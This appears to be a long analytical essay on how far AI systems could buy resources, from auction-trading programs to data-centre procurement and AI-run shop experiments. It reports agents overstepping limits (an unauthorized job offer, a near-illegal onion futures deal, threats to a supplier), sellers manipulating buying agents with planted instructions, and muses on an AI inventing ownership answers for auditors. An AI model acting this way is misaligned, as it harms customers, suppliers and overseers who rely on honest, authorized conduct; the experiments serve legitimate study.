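Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as a budget limit that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the organisers of a real market can only stop people from bidding money they don't have. The organisers don't know what the goods are worth to each buyer, and they would have to interrogate buyers to enforce the rule. The traders must therefore be applying the rule themselves, since they know their own values and refuse to lose money. The correction seems right, and it matters for economics because it means that the auction's rules alone don't produce the efficiency. It matters less for resource acquisition, because the traders only need to know their own values. A system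 that knows how much an hour of processing adds to its own project can refuse a bad deal without any model of the seller.

Their second objection is that the prices don't really converge. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 1.70 in markets with people and 8.53, about five times as much, in markets with the random programs.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, had already shown that the average price can be wrong too. Random traders come close to the price economic theory predicts when supply and demand are roughly mirror images, as in Gode and Sunder's markets, but they can miss it by a wide margin when supply and demand are lopsided. Suppose every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more units for sale than buyers want. Competition should push the price down to $50. But random sellers ask any price from $50 up, so every trade takes place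 at $50 or more and the average is too high. If every buyer values a unit at $100, each trade still creates the full $50 of gains, so the market may be perfectly efficient while buyers are badly overcharged.

Efficiency describes the whole market, but for a system acquiring resources, its own share matters more. A random buyer may pay $95 for something that others get for $84. Other traders will also find it easy to exploit. In Wright and Wellman's *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, a learning program found better strategies in a market of random traders.

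### Earning money from patterns

To fix this, Cliff and Bruten wrote a slightly more sophisticated program called "zero-intelligence plus". Each copy keeps a target profit margin and adjusts it a little after every bid, ask or trade it observes. It raises the margin when deals go through at better prices than it was asking for, and lowers the margin when rivals undercut its price. The program's prices came much closer to those of human traders.

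*Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) also describes tests at IBM in 2001 in which software traders, including this one, consistently outperformed people in the same auction. The people presumably knew far more about one another than the software did, but in an auction where traders can only name prices, that knowledge was not enough for them to match the software.

The other program in those tests was a version of a design by Gjerstad and John Dickhaut. As a seller, it uses the record of which past asks buyers accepted to estimate the chance that they would accept a given price now, then picks the price with the best expected profit. If its cost is $60, an ask of $90 that succeeds half the time earns $15 on average, and an ask of $80 that succeeds four times in five earns $16, so it asks for $80. I would put this at a crude level 4, because the program predicts how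 people will respond to its own offer, though it has no information about who they are. Cliff and Bruten's program stays at level 2 because it only follows the prices around it.

Real markets show patterns of this kind too. Ladley describes a model of the London Stock Exchange, by the physicist Doyne Farmer and colleagues, in which all orders arrive at random. Patient traders leave offers standing and impatient ones trade at once. With arrival rates set from exchange data, the model explained 96% of the variance in the spread (the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price) and 76% of the variance in how fast prices drifted. A program can earn the spread by continually offering to buy at, say, $99.90 and sell at $100.10. It needs good estimates of such rates to do this, but it doesn't need to know why anyone trades.

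Profiting from the spread takes much more than explaining it. The program's standing offer to buy at $99.90 is open to everyone, including someone who has just heard that the company is about to announce a loss and is eager to sell. The program then tends to own the most shares just when they are worth least, and it cannot use estimates of average arrival rates to identify the informed seller.

### Buying a company from someone who knows it better

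A well-known exercise in negotiation courses isolates this problem. A buyer wants to acquire a firm whose value to its owner, v, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows v. Under the buyer's management, the firm would be worth 1.5v. The buyer makes one bid, p, and the owner accepts if p is at least v.

A successful bid of 60 loses the buyer 15 on average. An owner who accepts 60 has a firm worth between 0 and 60 to them, or 30 on average, and such a firm is worth 45 on average to the buyer. The obvious calculation predicts a profit of 15 because it uses the firm's average value before the owner responds, which is 50 to the owner and 75 to the buyer.

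The same happens at any bid up to 100. Firms whose owners accept p are worth p/2 on average to those owners, and 0.75p to the buyer, who therefore loses a quarter of the price on each purchase. Since the owner accepts with probability p/100,

expected profit = (p/100) × (0.75p − p) = −p²/400

which is negative for every bid above zero. Bids above 100 only add to the price. The best bid is nothing at all, even though the firm is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner.

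The buyer can avoid this loss by applying one fact about people, that owners don't knowingly sell their firm for less than it is worth. Using this fact doesn't require a theory of mind, because a designer could build it into a purchasing program as a rule that halves the estimate. Having a theory of mind also doesn't guarantee that a buyer will use the fact. When William Samuelson and Max Bazerman gave the problem to students in the 1980s, most of them bid between 50 and 75. The students surely knew that owners avoid selling at a loss, but they didn't think to apply it.

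A system that lacked the fact could also learn it from its losses. At a bid of 60, one accepted bid in three still makes a profit, so the system would learn little from its first few purchases. By my calculation, it would need about a dozen purchases to tell the average loss from bad luck, and would lose around 180 in total. That loss is tolerable for a buyer of used graphics cards, who makes many similar deals, but much less so for a buyer of companies.

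Technical skill can also make up for the missing fact. If the firm were worth three times as much to the buyer as to the owner, an accepted bid of p would bring in 1.5p on average, and bidding 100 would be a good idea. The buyer breaks even at a factor of two. A system that is much better than the present owners at using what it buys can therefore profit while knowing very little about why they sell. This is one reason to doubt that ignorance of people would hold back a very capable buyer as much as it holds back an ordinary one.

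The problem mostly doesn't arise in ordinary shopping because the buyer can check the goods. A customer who rents a processor can run a speed test in the first minute and cancel if the machine is slow. The seller of a second-hand processor may know that it ran hot for three years when the buyer may not, so the buyer needs something like a warranty in place of the speed test. A system at level 3 can follow a rule such as "buy used equipment only with a warranty" without knowing what the rule protects it from.

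### Programs as customers

Computing time is probably the easiest major resource for a program to buy, because cloud providers have sold it through programming interfaces for about twenty years. The program sends a request, signed with a secret key, that states the type, number and region of the machines it wants. If the request is valid, the machines start within minutes and the provider bills the customer for the time. Providers also publish their prices as data files. The program needs to know only the documented procedure and doesn't have to deal with a salesperson.

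In 2025 several companies published similar procedures for shopping in general, with AI agents in mind as the customers:

- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets an agent open a checkout with a shop. The shop gets a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount, so the agent never handles the customer's card number.
- Google's Agent Payments Protocol is built around "mandates", which are statements that the customer signs cryptographically. A mandate may approve one particular basket, or may set conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline, under which the agent can buy while the customer is away.
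- x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, uses an old and long-neglected web status code, 402, "Payment Required". A program asks a server for something and gets back a price and an address. It signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached.

The first two make the customer's consent easy to verify, so they assume there is a customer. Someone with a card or a bank account has to sign, and the payment can be traced to that person. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all US states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of it or reviewed it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs, and the programs gain no legal standing of their own.

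A seller using x402 doesn't need the buyer's name, an account or a password. Whoever controls the funds can pay, including a program with a funded wallet. What it can buy this way is mostly digital and cheap, such as a single database query, and somebody must first put money in the wallet. Exchanges that turn ordinary money into digital currency generally check their customers' identity, so a person often still has to pass an identity check before the wallet is funded.

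Cloud providers also know who their customers are, because the secret key belongs to an account that a person or company opened. (A later section covers how AI agents fare when they face identity checks.) New customers often cannot rent the most powerful graphics processors until the provider approves a request for a higher quota, and the provider may ask what the machines are for. If the true answer is a good one, a program can fill in the request form at level 3.

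The system with a thousand hours to buy needs no more than level 3, because it has its owner's account, a published price and a machine that it can test. Interface designers have already done much of the work that level 3 requires. The system could buy electricity, storage or standard parts in much the same way, as long as its orders are too small to move the price and the seller isn't hiding anything important about the goods. Once it has used the thousand hours to finish its simulation, its account is empty, and it has to get more money from its owner or earn it to go on buying. It could earn money at level 2 by trading on patterns, but the profits attract other programs that look for the same patterns, and a trader that grows large enough begins to move the prices it is trying to predict.

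## Buying at industrial scale

Suppose the system's next simulation needs a data centre that draws one gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which is about that size, needs $32 billion for buildings and equipment, a plot larger than 450 soccer fields, a few thousand construction workers and around two years to build. The thousand hours cost $2,000, so this purchase is sixteen million times as large. No provider posts a price for it, and the buyer also needs the agreement of some people who aren't selling anything.

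### What changes with size

A small buyer can ignore its own effect on the price, and a large one cannot. Let s be the buyer's share of a market, and let e be the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price rises by 1%. If the buyer increases its order by 1% and nobody else changes theirs, total demand rises by s%, and the price has to rise by s/e% to bring out the extra supply. The buyer pays the higher price on everything it buys, so at a price of p, one more unit really costs

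p × (1 + s/e)

For the thousand hours, s is practically zero, so there is almost no extra cost. But suppose a buyer wants a fifth of a year's supply of large transformers, and a 1% rise in price increases supply by only half a percent. Each additional transformer then adds 1.4 times its price to the buyer's total bill. To plan such an order, the buyer has to estimate e, which describes how manufacturers respond to price, and that requires at least a crude form of level 4. The formula also leaves out changes in rivals' orders, and in practice rivals may rush to order before the price goes up.

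Refusals matter more too, because the owner of a half-finished data centre has only one grid operator and one local government to deal with.

### From land to loans

Land is probably the easiest part, as long as the sellers don't know who is buying. A plot of this size may have several owners, and each can hold out for more money after learning that a rich buyer needs every piece. In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company bought its land in Florida through companies whose names didn't reveal the connection, and nearby prices rose sharply when a newspaper identified the buyer. A designer could give a system a rule to hide the buyer's identity, but noticing that an owner has become suspicious takes level 5. Buying the land usually takes months.

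The connection to the grid takes much longer. The developer sends a request to the grid operator, whose engineers study whether the network can carry the load safely and what would need to be added. The main US figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and cover power plants, not data centres. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years in 2025, and plants took more than five years to start operating. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. Data centres may wait for a shorter or longer time, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in a 2026 report on AI and energy that both kinds of request strain the same system of studies. The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay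 about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Filling in the request takes level 3.

A developer can avoid this queue by generating power on site, usually from gas. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts such projects in the United States at 47 gigawatts. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, satellite images show that work has begun on about a fifth of them. The IEA also calculates that these sites need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than they use, because their load varies and the supply must not fail.

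*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, gives a wait of about five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers. Placing the order takes level 3, but moving up the queue can take more. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, yet manufacturers have been cautious about building new factories, presumably because they worry that the boom could end before the factories pay for themselves. Any buyer can offer a higher price and hope to take another customer's place, but one who understands this worry can also offer to pay in advance or commit to ten years of orders.

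Chips come from even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most AI processors, and three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. According to the newsletter, the wait for high-end memory is one to two years, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. In a shortage, the supplier decides which buyers to serve. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, told analysts in 2024 that he and Elon Musk, neither of them short of money, had taken Nvidia's chief executive to dinner and begged him for processors. To persuade a supplier like this, a buyer has to know what the supplier wants besides money, such as customers who will use the chips quickly or who will still be ordering in five years, and this is level 5.

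Governments also decide who may buy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. By August the US government had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. A Chinese company that understood Nvidia perfectly would still have needed government permission to buy it.

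The buyer must also raise money, because data centres have become too expensive for technology companies to pay for entirely out of their own funds. The IEA therefore expects the pace of building to depend on conditions and sentiment in capital markets. Lenders want to know who will rent the machines, and what the buildings would be worth if nobody did. Borrowing on this scale takes months of negotiation and level 5 knowledge, and the borrower must be someone who can sign for the loan.

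### Neighbours and officials

People who live near a data centre usually gain little from it and may worry about noise, water and their electricity bills. Developers can rarely avoid having neighbours. Of the 21 large AI sites that Kauf counts under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* lists obstacles including local opposition to a site in Michigan and a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's partners were already building one.

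A much larger obstacle appeared in Texas on August 3, 2026. Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the applicants. As Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) explains, each project has to disclose:

- its financing, including public money and tax breaks
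- how much power it will use, and how much of that it will generate itself
- its water use and cooling systems
- what it will do about noise, light and traffic
- who owns and controls it

ERCOT also postponed the study that was going to divide capacity among a first batch of projects.

According to the IEA, large users were asking ERCOT for 63 gigawatts in December 2024. The figure had passed 230 gigawatts by January 2026 and was 474 by the time of the pause, more than five times the highest demand ever recorded on that grid. About 90% of the requests came from data centres.

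Some of the missing knowledge was basic. According to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, the commission had earlier asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and 28 replied. It isn't clear how much the low response rate contributed to the governor's decision. Still, a system at level 3 that answered every official letter would have been a more cooperative applicant than most of these human-staffed companies.

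Predicting the pause would have been harder. Abbott had called Texas the country's AI epicentre less than a year earlier, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. A well-informed observer could have noticed that criticism of data centres was growing in both parties and that Abbott was running for re-election. In July, New York had also stopped similar projects for a year. Anyone who predicted the Texas pause in time could have prepared for it, because it exempts sites that generate their own power and sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimates that the pause could delay about 300 large data centres but leaves many others untouched.

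For an AI system buying through a company, the ownership question might be the hardest on the list. Either the system tells the state who is in control, or it must invent an answer that an auditor will believe, which takes level 5.

### A data centre in 122 days

Elon Musk's company xAI has built data centers faster than anyone else. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that its first site in Memphis, Tennessee, took 122 days to build and draws about 300 megawatts. For the second, xAI bought a warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The company skipped some of the slowest steps by moving into existing buildings and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

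The disputes came afterwards, and the data centre kept running throughout them. In the spring of 2025, environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs of the first site. xAI had no air permit for them at the time, and county officials had treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year. In June the same lawyers gave notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue, and in July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

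So xAI's speed depended partly on county officials' tolerance, or on a correct guess about it, which is level 4. A system that had never heard of air permits might have done the same thing and got just as far, or the county might have shut it down in the first week. With a less prominent owner, a shutdown seems more likely.

Such records also make the process look quicker than it is. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that someone has begun clearing land or building, which leaves out the time developers spend finding a site and negotiating for it. Construction can also take longer than forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that five sites would pass one gigawatt by July 2026, after 1 to 3.6 years of construction. In Epoch's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest was the second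 Memphis site, at about 946 megawatts, so apparently none of the five had passed one gigawatt on time.

### Are people the bottleneck?

A better understanding of people wouldn't necessarily shorten every delay that involves them. The delays in industrial purchases therefore don't show that a system without knowledge of people would get stuck. The table separates delays that involve people from delays that a better understanding of people would shorten. The "months" given for land and loans is a rough estimate, because no one seems to publish averages for them.

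| Step | Level needed | Typical wait | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3, or 5 if owners hold out | Months | Knowing what the owners want |
| Grid connection | 3 | Over 5 years for power plants | More lines, and more engineers to do the studies |
| Gas turbines | 3, or 5 to move up the queue | About 5 years | More factories, or another buyer's place |
| Transformers | 3, or 5 to move up the queue | 2–3 years | More factories, or another buyer's place |
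| Chips and memory | 5 | 1–2 years for memory | More factories, the supplier's favour, or an export licence |
| Loans | 5 | Months | Knowing what lenders fear, and standing to borrow |
| Permits | 3, or 5 if someone objects | Months to many years | Complete applications and fewer objections |
| Neighbours and officials | 5 | No typical length | Knowing their concerns, or choosing another place |
| Construction | 3 | About 2 years | Money, or an existing building |

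Many of these waits overlap. A developer can order turbines while its lawyers apply for permits, so the whole project takes about as long as its slowest step. If the turbines take five years and the permits take three, the project would still take about five years even if a system understood officials well enough to get the permits in one.

On the other hand, a factory's output limits the industry as a whole more than it limits any single buyer. Turbine makers can only build so many turbines a year, but contracts determine who gets them, and contracts depend on people. Knowledge of people can therefore help a system get its own gigawatt sooner, even if the world's supply hasn't grown.

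Mining has longer records of what causes delay, and it matters to any buyer who needs more copper than existing mines can supply. The Mining Association of Canada's *2023 Report* (2023) cites an IEA estimate of almost 17 years from discovery to production, based on 35 mines that opened between 2010 and 2019. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) finds an average of 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 for 29 projects that have not yet opened, and attributes most of the recent delays to permits.

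The figure of nearly 30 years needs some caution, because it relies on estimated opening dates and the projects that moved quickly have already left the group. Manalo's comparison with the 1990s, when mines supposedly opened five times faster, is weaker still. The study covers only mines discovered since 1990, so a mine in it that opened in 1999 cannot have taken more than nine years. Crux Investor, an investment site, divides S&P's earlier average of 16.3 years into 12.3 for exploration and studies, 1.7 between the studies and construction, and 2.3 for construction. If this is right, removing the entire 1.7-year gap would save about a tenth of the time, although some of the work on permits and finance probably falls within the 12.3 years.

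Geology and money also matter a great deal. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025* attributes the slow growth in base metal output to falling ore quality, long lead times and permits. Copper output grew 1.9% a year between 2015 and 2024, while lithium output grew 34% a year between 2021 and 2024. Lithium miners need permits too, so permits alone cannot explain the difference.

Sometimes people are clearly the obstacle, but understanding them would not remove it. The Resolution copper project in Arizona dates from the mid-1990s and may not produce anything until the mid-2030s. Native American tribes consider the site sacred and have opposed the mine for years, and Rio Tinto, which leads the project, knows this well. In March 2026 a court allowed the company to take over the land and the project's final environmental impact statement won approval, but state permits for water, air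 and mining waste are still pending, and the copper is a kilometre underground. Ecuador issued an environmental licence for the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked it four months later, after protests by farmers, Indigenous groups and local authorities who feared for the region's water. Better knowledge might have led the owner to look for gold somewhere else, but it would hardly have changed what the farmers wanted.

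Looking elsewhere can work even without that knowledge. Of the generating capacity that developers applied to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Some developers never meant to build at every site they applied for. If each application had an independent 13% chance of success, ten applications would give a 75% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). A system at level 3 could apply in many places and build wherever nobody stopped it, much as a player in the café game can try each café in turn. But grid operators have noticed developers applying at many sites. According to the IEA, many operators now ask for larger payments up front and set tighter deadlines, which makes each failed attempt more expensive.

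### Hiring the knowledge

So far, the system has had to know everything itself, but human buyers rarely do. The investor behind a data centre pays lawyers, brokers and managers to draft land contracts and calm angry residents. After the Texas pause, according to International Business Times UK, attorneys at Troutman Pepper Locke advised investors to review when they would commit money and on what terms their partners could walk away. An investor could follow this advice without knowing why the governor had changed course. If the system can also buy knowledge of people, it may need only enough of its own to choose, pay and check the people it hires.

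This objection to the incapacity claim is serious, but it faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent has its own interests and usually knows more about the job. The principal sees the result but often can't tell whether a bad one came from bad luck or laziness.

Take a manager who has to get the grid agreement signed. She has an 80% chance of success if she works hard and a 50% chance if she doesn't, and she would want $200,000 to make the extra effort worthwhile. The system offers a bonus, B, if she succeeds. Hard work pays for her only if

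0.8B − 200,000 ≥ 0.5B

so B must be at least 200,000/0.3, or about $667,000. If the system offers $500,000, the extra effort raises her expected bonus by only $150,000, and she will take it easy. Setting the right bonus means predicting how she will respond to it, which is level 4.

The system doesn't have to predict her threshold well, though, because in a $32 billion project it can afford to offer her $5 million. Generous offers can replace a fair amount of knowledge about people.

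A large bonus also makes it more tempting to cheat. She could get the signature by promising the county a new water plant that the system will later have to pay for, or report an agreement that doesn't exist. A system with excellent technical knowledge can check whether electricity is arriving and whether the processors pass a speed test, probably better than most human owners. It would have more trouble finding out whether she had offended the neighbours, misled a regulator or hired a relative. If it pays only for what it can measure, she has a reason to neglect everything else, and neglected neighbours can delay a project by years.

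The system could hire an auditor to check on a manager, but then it has to consider whether the auditor is honest or colluding with her. Choosing managers and auditors is hard for the same reason as buying a company from an owner who knows it better. Candidates know their own faults, and the bad ones may be especially eager to take the job. Licences, references and track records help, and a system can check them at level 3. To suspect that a manager with perfect references is lying, it has to consider what she wants and what she thinks it will find out, which is level 5.

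Hiring therefore brings back the need for level 4 knowledge of everyone on the payroll and some level 5 knowledge of the few people with real discretion. That is far less than understanding a county, a governor, a chip supplier and a group of banks. Millions of people already own small parts of data centres through their pension funds and couldn't name a manager. Boards, auditors and courts do most of the checking for them. But these owners have very little control over what the data centres do, and they can rely on the courts only because the law recognises them as owners. A system without legal standing would need a person or company to sue on its behalf if a manager stole its money.

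The system may not have to hire a person. A language model has learned a lot about how people negotiate and complain, and it costs far less than a law firm. A system trained only on physics could use one to write to the landowners and answer the state's questionnaire, as long as the model could handle a budget without losing the money.

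## What happens when AI agents are set to earn and spend

Since early 2025, several companies have tested whether language models can manage a budget without losing the money. A typical test gives the model email, a search engine and a way to place orders, then runs it in a loop, choosing one action after another for weeks or months of simulated or real time. A model set up this way is called an agent. All of these models know a great deal about people, so the tests can't directly show how a system without that knowledge would do. But researchers can usually tell from an agent's records how it lost money, and often a better understanding of people would not have helped.

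### Losing track of a delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a study from the AI-testing start-up Andon Labs, gave each of nine language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find wholesalers on the web, order from them by email and set prices. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about the real companies, and a formula determined how much customers bought.

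Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person who did the same job for five hours without preparation ended with $844. The other seven models averaged less than the person, and four of them averaged less than the $500 they had started with. The agents were also erratic, and Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

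Most of the collapses began when the agent tried to stock its machine too early. On the morning an order was due, it told its helper program to fill the machine, but the goods were not arriving until later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited, but it usually treated the error as a disaster. In one run, Claude announced that the business had closed and then, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, reported the charges to the FBI as theft. A smaller Claude model threatened a supplier that had already delivered, shortening its deadline from thirty days to one second.

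Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their memory had filled up. They found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day an agent's memory filled and the day its sales stopped, and agents with more memory did worse. Whatever the cause, the agents could have avoided these failures without knowing anything about suppliers, because a program with one extra line to check the stock again the next day would have survived.

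Failures of this kind have become much less damaging. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That figure comes from a contest in which several agents ran competing machines, so it isn't strictly comparable with the Opus 4.6 result. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, more than five times as much as Opus 5 made.

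Agents still lose track of things, but the mistakes now cost them some profit instead of the whole business. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had five recent models each operate 20 simulated vending machines from one warehouse for 180 days. All fifteen runs ended with more than the starting capital of 40,000 yuan. In one run, Moonshot's Kimi K3 tried to send out 49 batches of products that the warehouse didn't have enough of. DeepSeek's model paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before. Another agent corrected four impossible deliveries, then ordered the same four again five days later.

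### Onions and identity checks

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic gave a version of Claude a similar job in the real world, running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 at first and later Sonnet 4 and 4.5. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, mostly Anthropic employees, through the office chat system.

One employee asked Claudius to agree on a price for onions to be bought in January. Claudius now had a manager, another copy of Claude named Seymour Cash, which drew up the terms. The two sides would fix the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound and in January settle the difference from the market price. In the United States this is a futures contract, and a 1958 law bans futures contracts on onions. The two agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law. Claudius also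 offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop, although this is well below California's minimum wage and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

These are failures at level 3, rules and procedures, but they may not come from missing knowledge. A current language model could probably describe the onion law if asked. The agents lacked the habit of checking whether a rule applied before making a deal. One of the changes that helped the shop most was requiring Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery time before quoting either. Anthropic also changed the inventory system to always display what Claudius had paid for each item. Weekly losses then became rare. Some of the improvement therefore came from knowledge that people had built into the agent's surroundings.

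The agent doesn't have to prove who it is in any of these tests, because a company does that for it. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco, and put a Claude-based agent named Luna in charge. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company also obtained the permits and legally employs the staff, as bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports, citing Bloomberg. Luna found painters on a review site, briefed them by phone, paid them, and interviewed job applicants, all without needing legal standing of its own.

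The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, included identity checks among its tasks on obtaining money and computing power. Models at the time could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass the checks. That result is a year and a half old and comes from models several generations behind today's. It is also weak evidence about knowledge, since the agents may have failed only because they lacked standing.

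### A shop full of candles

Predicting what people will buy takes level 4, and the agents' record on this is mixed. In its first months at Anthropic, Claudius quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. But according to Anthropic, when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius passed up the sale, replying that it would keep the request in mind. It also kept selling cola for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same cola free, even after a customer pointed this out.

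Luna made stranger choices at Andon Market. Its best-known habit was repeatedly ordering candles, as reported in SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), drawing on The New York Times, reports that Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom but put them on sale in the shop instead. Nothing had a price tag, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days.

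Luna predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop missed that target. Early Bloomberg figures, relayed by bzh.life, show a loss of about $13,000 and a break-even point that Luna estimated at about $500 a day. Rent alone is $250 a day. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (2026) reports that Luna decided to fire an employee in August. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local news report. That month, t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) described the staff as content.

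It is hard to say how much of this loss is Luna's fault. New shops often lose money in their first year, particularly on expensive streets, and Andon Labs did not open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. The company runs the shop to study AI agents, and the publicity may be worth more to it than the sales. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presents the company's Stockholm café, which another agent manages, as more successful. Distill Intelligence, an automated company news site, reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, roughly $5,000, but gives no profit figure.

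Still, Luna's candle purchases suggest that general knowledge of people doesn't easily turn into good predictions about particular customers. Luna could presumably write a convincing essay about local shoppers, but a much simpler program that reordered only what had sold in the past month would have stopped buying candles sooner.

### Talking an agent into a bad deal

Anthropic's employees soon found that they could get discounts by asking for them. Claudius handed out discount codes, reduced prices it had already quoted, and gave away a tungsten cube, one of its most expensive products. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but brought them back within days.

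Anthropic hoped Seymour Cash, the manager, would be stricter. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects much of the trouble comes from training the models to be helpful, which leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

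Anthropic then gave the set-up to reporters at The Wall Street Journal. The newsroom's agent started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

More knowledge of people might not have helped Claudius. A language model can explain how a con works, and may even identify one when somebody describes it, but a model that tends to please whoever it is talking to will still give in. An ordinary vending machine has no model of people, and it can't be talked into a discount because it doesn't process what customers say, though it can be cheated in other ways.

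A larger experiment tested buyers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which one set of agents shopped for customers and another set sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase succeeded only if it included everything the customer had asked for, such as a particular dish and live music. The customer's gain was

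U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. V was twice the average price of the items. If the average price of a meal is $10, a suitable meal for $8 therefore gives a gain of $12, and an unsuitable one for $8 gives a loss of $8.

Some of the businesses tried to manipulate the buying agents with false awards, invented reviews, scares about competitors' food, or text disguised as instructions to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4o and two small open models were not, and the false instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

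But sellers often didn't need to persuade anyone, because replying first was enough. When three businesses made equally good offers, the agents chose the first one they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and hardly ever chose the third. Suppose three suitable offers of $8, $10 and $12 arrive in random order. A buyer who takes the first pays $10 on average, while one who waits for all three pays $8. Waiting and comparing requires only level 2, so this was a failure of method. Customers' total gain also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which Bansal and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

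Newer models have not always been better at resisting persuasion. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on Vending-Bench than the model before it. In its documentation for Opus 4.8, Anthropic attributed this partly to weak resistance to hostile agents, according to a post by one of Andon Labs' founders that Backlist reproduces.

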